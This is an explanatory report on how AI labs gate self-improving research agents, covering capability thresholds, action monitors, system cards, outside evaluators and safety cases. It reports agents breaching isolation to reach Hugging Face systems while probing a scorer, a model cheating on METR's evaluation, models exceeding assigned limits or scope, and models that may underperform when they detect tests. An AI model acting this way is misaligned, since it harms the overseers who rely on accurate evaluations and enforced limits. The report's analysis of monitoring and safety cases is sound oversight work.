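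As the two companies describe it, Claude and OpenAI's agents write code and run experiments for a training process that produces a different model, whereas a Gödel machine rewrites itself and continues in the changed form. People decide whether to train, pause or release the new model, so the loop is easier to interrupt. The result is harder to inspect, because a new model is a set of weights shaped by thousands of contributions from people and models, whereas a reviewer can read the changes that a coding agent makes to its own Python files.

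Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. Anthropic regards this weakness as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. OpenAI's figures fit this description, since high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what its agents write.

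### The gates in use

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both use such thresholds. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capabilities, so OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research environments.

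To conclude that a model is below a threshold, testers have to show that it can't do something. A failed attempt is evidence of this only if the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough time, and if the model performed as well as it could. A model that detects it is being tested might perform below its ability.

Alignment evaluations test for harmful behaviour that nobody requested, such as going beyond the limits of a task. Misuse evaluations measure whether a model helps people who ask for something harmful. Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. The company has broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

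Anthropic also checks individual actions. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews completed actions and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. These figures cover only what the monitors catch. Estimating how many dangerous actions they miss would require planting known examples and counting how many get through.

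### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

A system card is a company's description of a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 with the model on 22 September. The table gives the card's main conclusions about dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

| Subject | Conclusion | How Anthropic worded its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Treated as able to help make known weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2) | It "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 |
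| Replacing AI researchers | Not able to do so | It "remains far from substituting" for them |
| Speed of AI research | No sustained doubling of the pace because of AI | Internal measures "do not show" one |
| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Low risk | The overall assessment "remains" the same |
| Novel offensive cyber capabilities | None found | "We see no indication" |
| Critical-severity jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards | None found | "We have not found evidence" |

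None of these conclusions comes with a probability or an error rate. Several are based on a search that found nothing, so they are only as strong as that search. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because it assumes randomly drawn tests and attackers choose their own inputs.

Anthropic's judgement of Opus 5.5 on novel weapons depends partly on its earlier judgement of Mythos 5.1. It had concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it found that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses it had considered disqualifying. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 states that conclusion only "with some uncertainty", and the uncertainty carries over to any model judged by comparison. The same document explains why Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents came to light. The rating responded to evidence,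 but the two labels don't show how much the estimated risk rose.

Opus 5.5 was not safer in every respect. When Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. In single exchanges, it gave harmless responses slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5. A gate that allowed no decline on any safety test would have rejected it.

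Anthropic instead relied on safeguards around the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes one of them, a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Relying on such safeguards can be sound, but it makes them more important, so the case for releasing the model has to include evidence that they work.

Help Net Security also reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85 percent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that every attempt was low in severity and that the model reported each one. The reduction is encouraging, but if testers learn of attempts mainly through the model's own reports, they may miss the ones it conceals.

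Many of the card's results compare Opus 5.5 with recent models, describing it as "comparable" or "slightly lower". Small losses could therefore add up over several releases, as they can with a statistical gate that allows a margin. Capability thresholds protect against this if they stay fixed, because each new model must then meet the same standard. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons between its two most recent risk reports. Both changes may have been justified, but a series of models has not maintained an invariant if each passed a threshold that was later changed for the next.

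### What outside testers can add

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access and five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies or assess the model's alignment, so its results can support Anthropic's conclusion about AI research but not its rating of the risk from misalignment.

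The agreement involved no payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. For an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR (2026) detected so much cheating by the model in that evaluation that the estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

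In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the argument about AI research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The Opus 5.5 card at least addresses that possibility with its measure of a twofold acceleration.

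Such measurements may be getting less reliable as they become more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer and closer access might help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees' access. The evaluators could then observe how models behave in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs that a model is being tested.

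### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before further frontier reinforcement-learning runs. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and changes in ways that earn higher scores. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and states the assumptions that connect them. Requiring one before a training run makes sense because agents already act during training, long before release.

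Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has much of this structure. It claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each of these four lines of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. One such reason, which the report lists as a limitation, could be that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

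Another claim is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, there is a 2 percent chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail to prevent a catastrophe. If the terms mean 1 percent and 70 percent, the chance is 0.3 percent, about a seventh as high.

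A safety case for a training run would need premises such as those below, some of which are open to proof.

| Premise | What could support it |
|---|---|
| Agents can reach only approved machines and files | Proof from a model of the network and its permissions, with tests that the real network matches the model |
| No agent can change the scorer, the test data or the logs | Proof about access rights, with the same tests |
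| Every action passes through the monitor first | Proof, if one small program carries out all the actions |
| The monitor recognises dangerous actions | Tests with known and newly invented attacks |
| The model is below a capability threshold | Tests, assuming that the model did its best |
| The model behaves equally well when it doesn't suspect a test | Observation in ordinary use, and other indirect tests |
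| The list of possible harms is complete | Expert judgement and experience of past incidents |

The first three premises concern software that stays the same while the model changes. They describe much of what a protected verification layer needs, and proofs of them would hold for any model that later ran in the same environment. The next three depend on what a particular model has learned, so they have to be tested again for each new model. Neither proof nor testing is enough for the last premise, because a harm that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the specification and the tests.

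### A failure of isolation and a cancelled release

During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The first premise in the table was therefore false, so a proof that relied on it would not have protected the real system. The second premise also needs support, even if no agent has ever tried to alter a score, because an agent trained to earn a high score may find any information about how the scorer works useful.

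On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Restricting one model can shift work to others, as OpenAI's figures for August show. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure environments, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. If those other models can also help to build a successor, restricting the most capable model slows the overall loop much less than it slows work on that model.

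The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did not need a proof, because a few clear violations are enough to show that a model breaks a rule. The decision is good evidence that a company's tests can block a valuable product, but it gives little evidence of how often they let a bad one through.

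A decision about public release also comes late for a model that helps with research, because the model may already have spent months writing code and running experiments inside the company. In its August report, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from outside use of its models to be less likely than from internal use, at least for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or expects only in particular contexts. It separately reviews models before internal use, and this earlier review is more important for models that help to build their successors.
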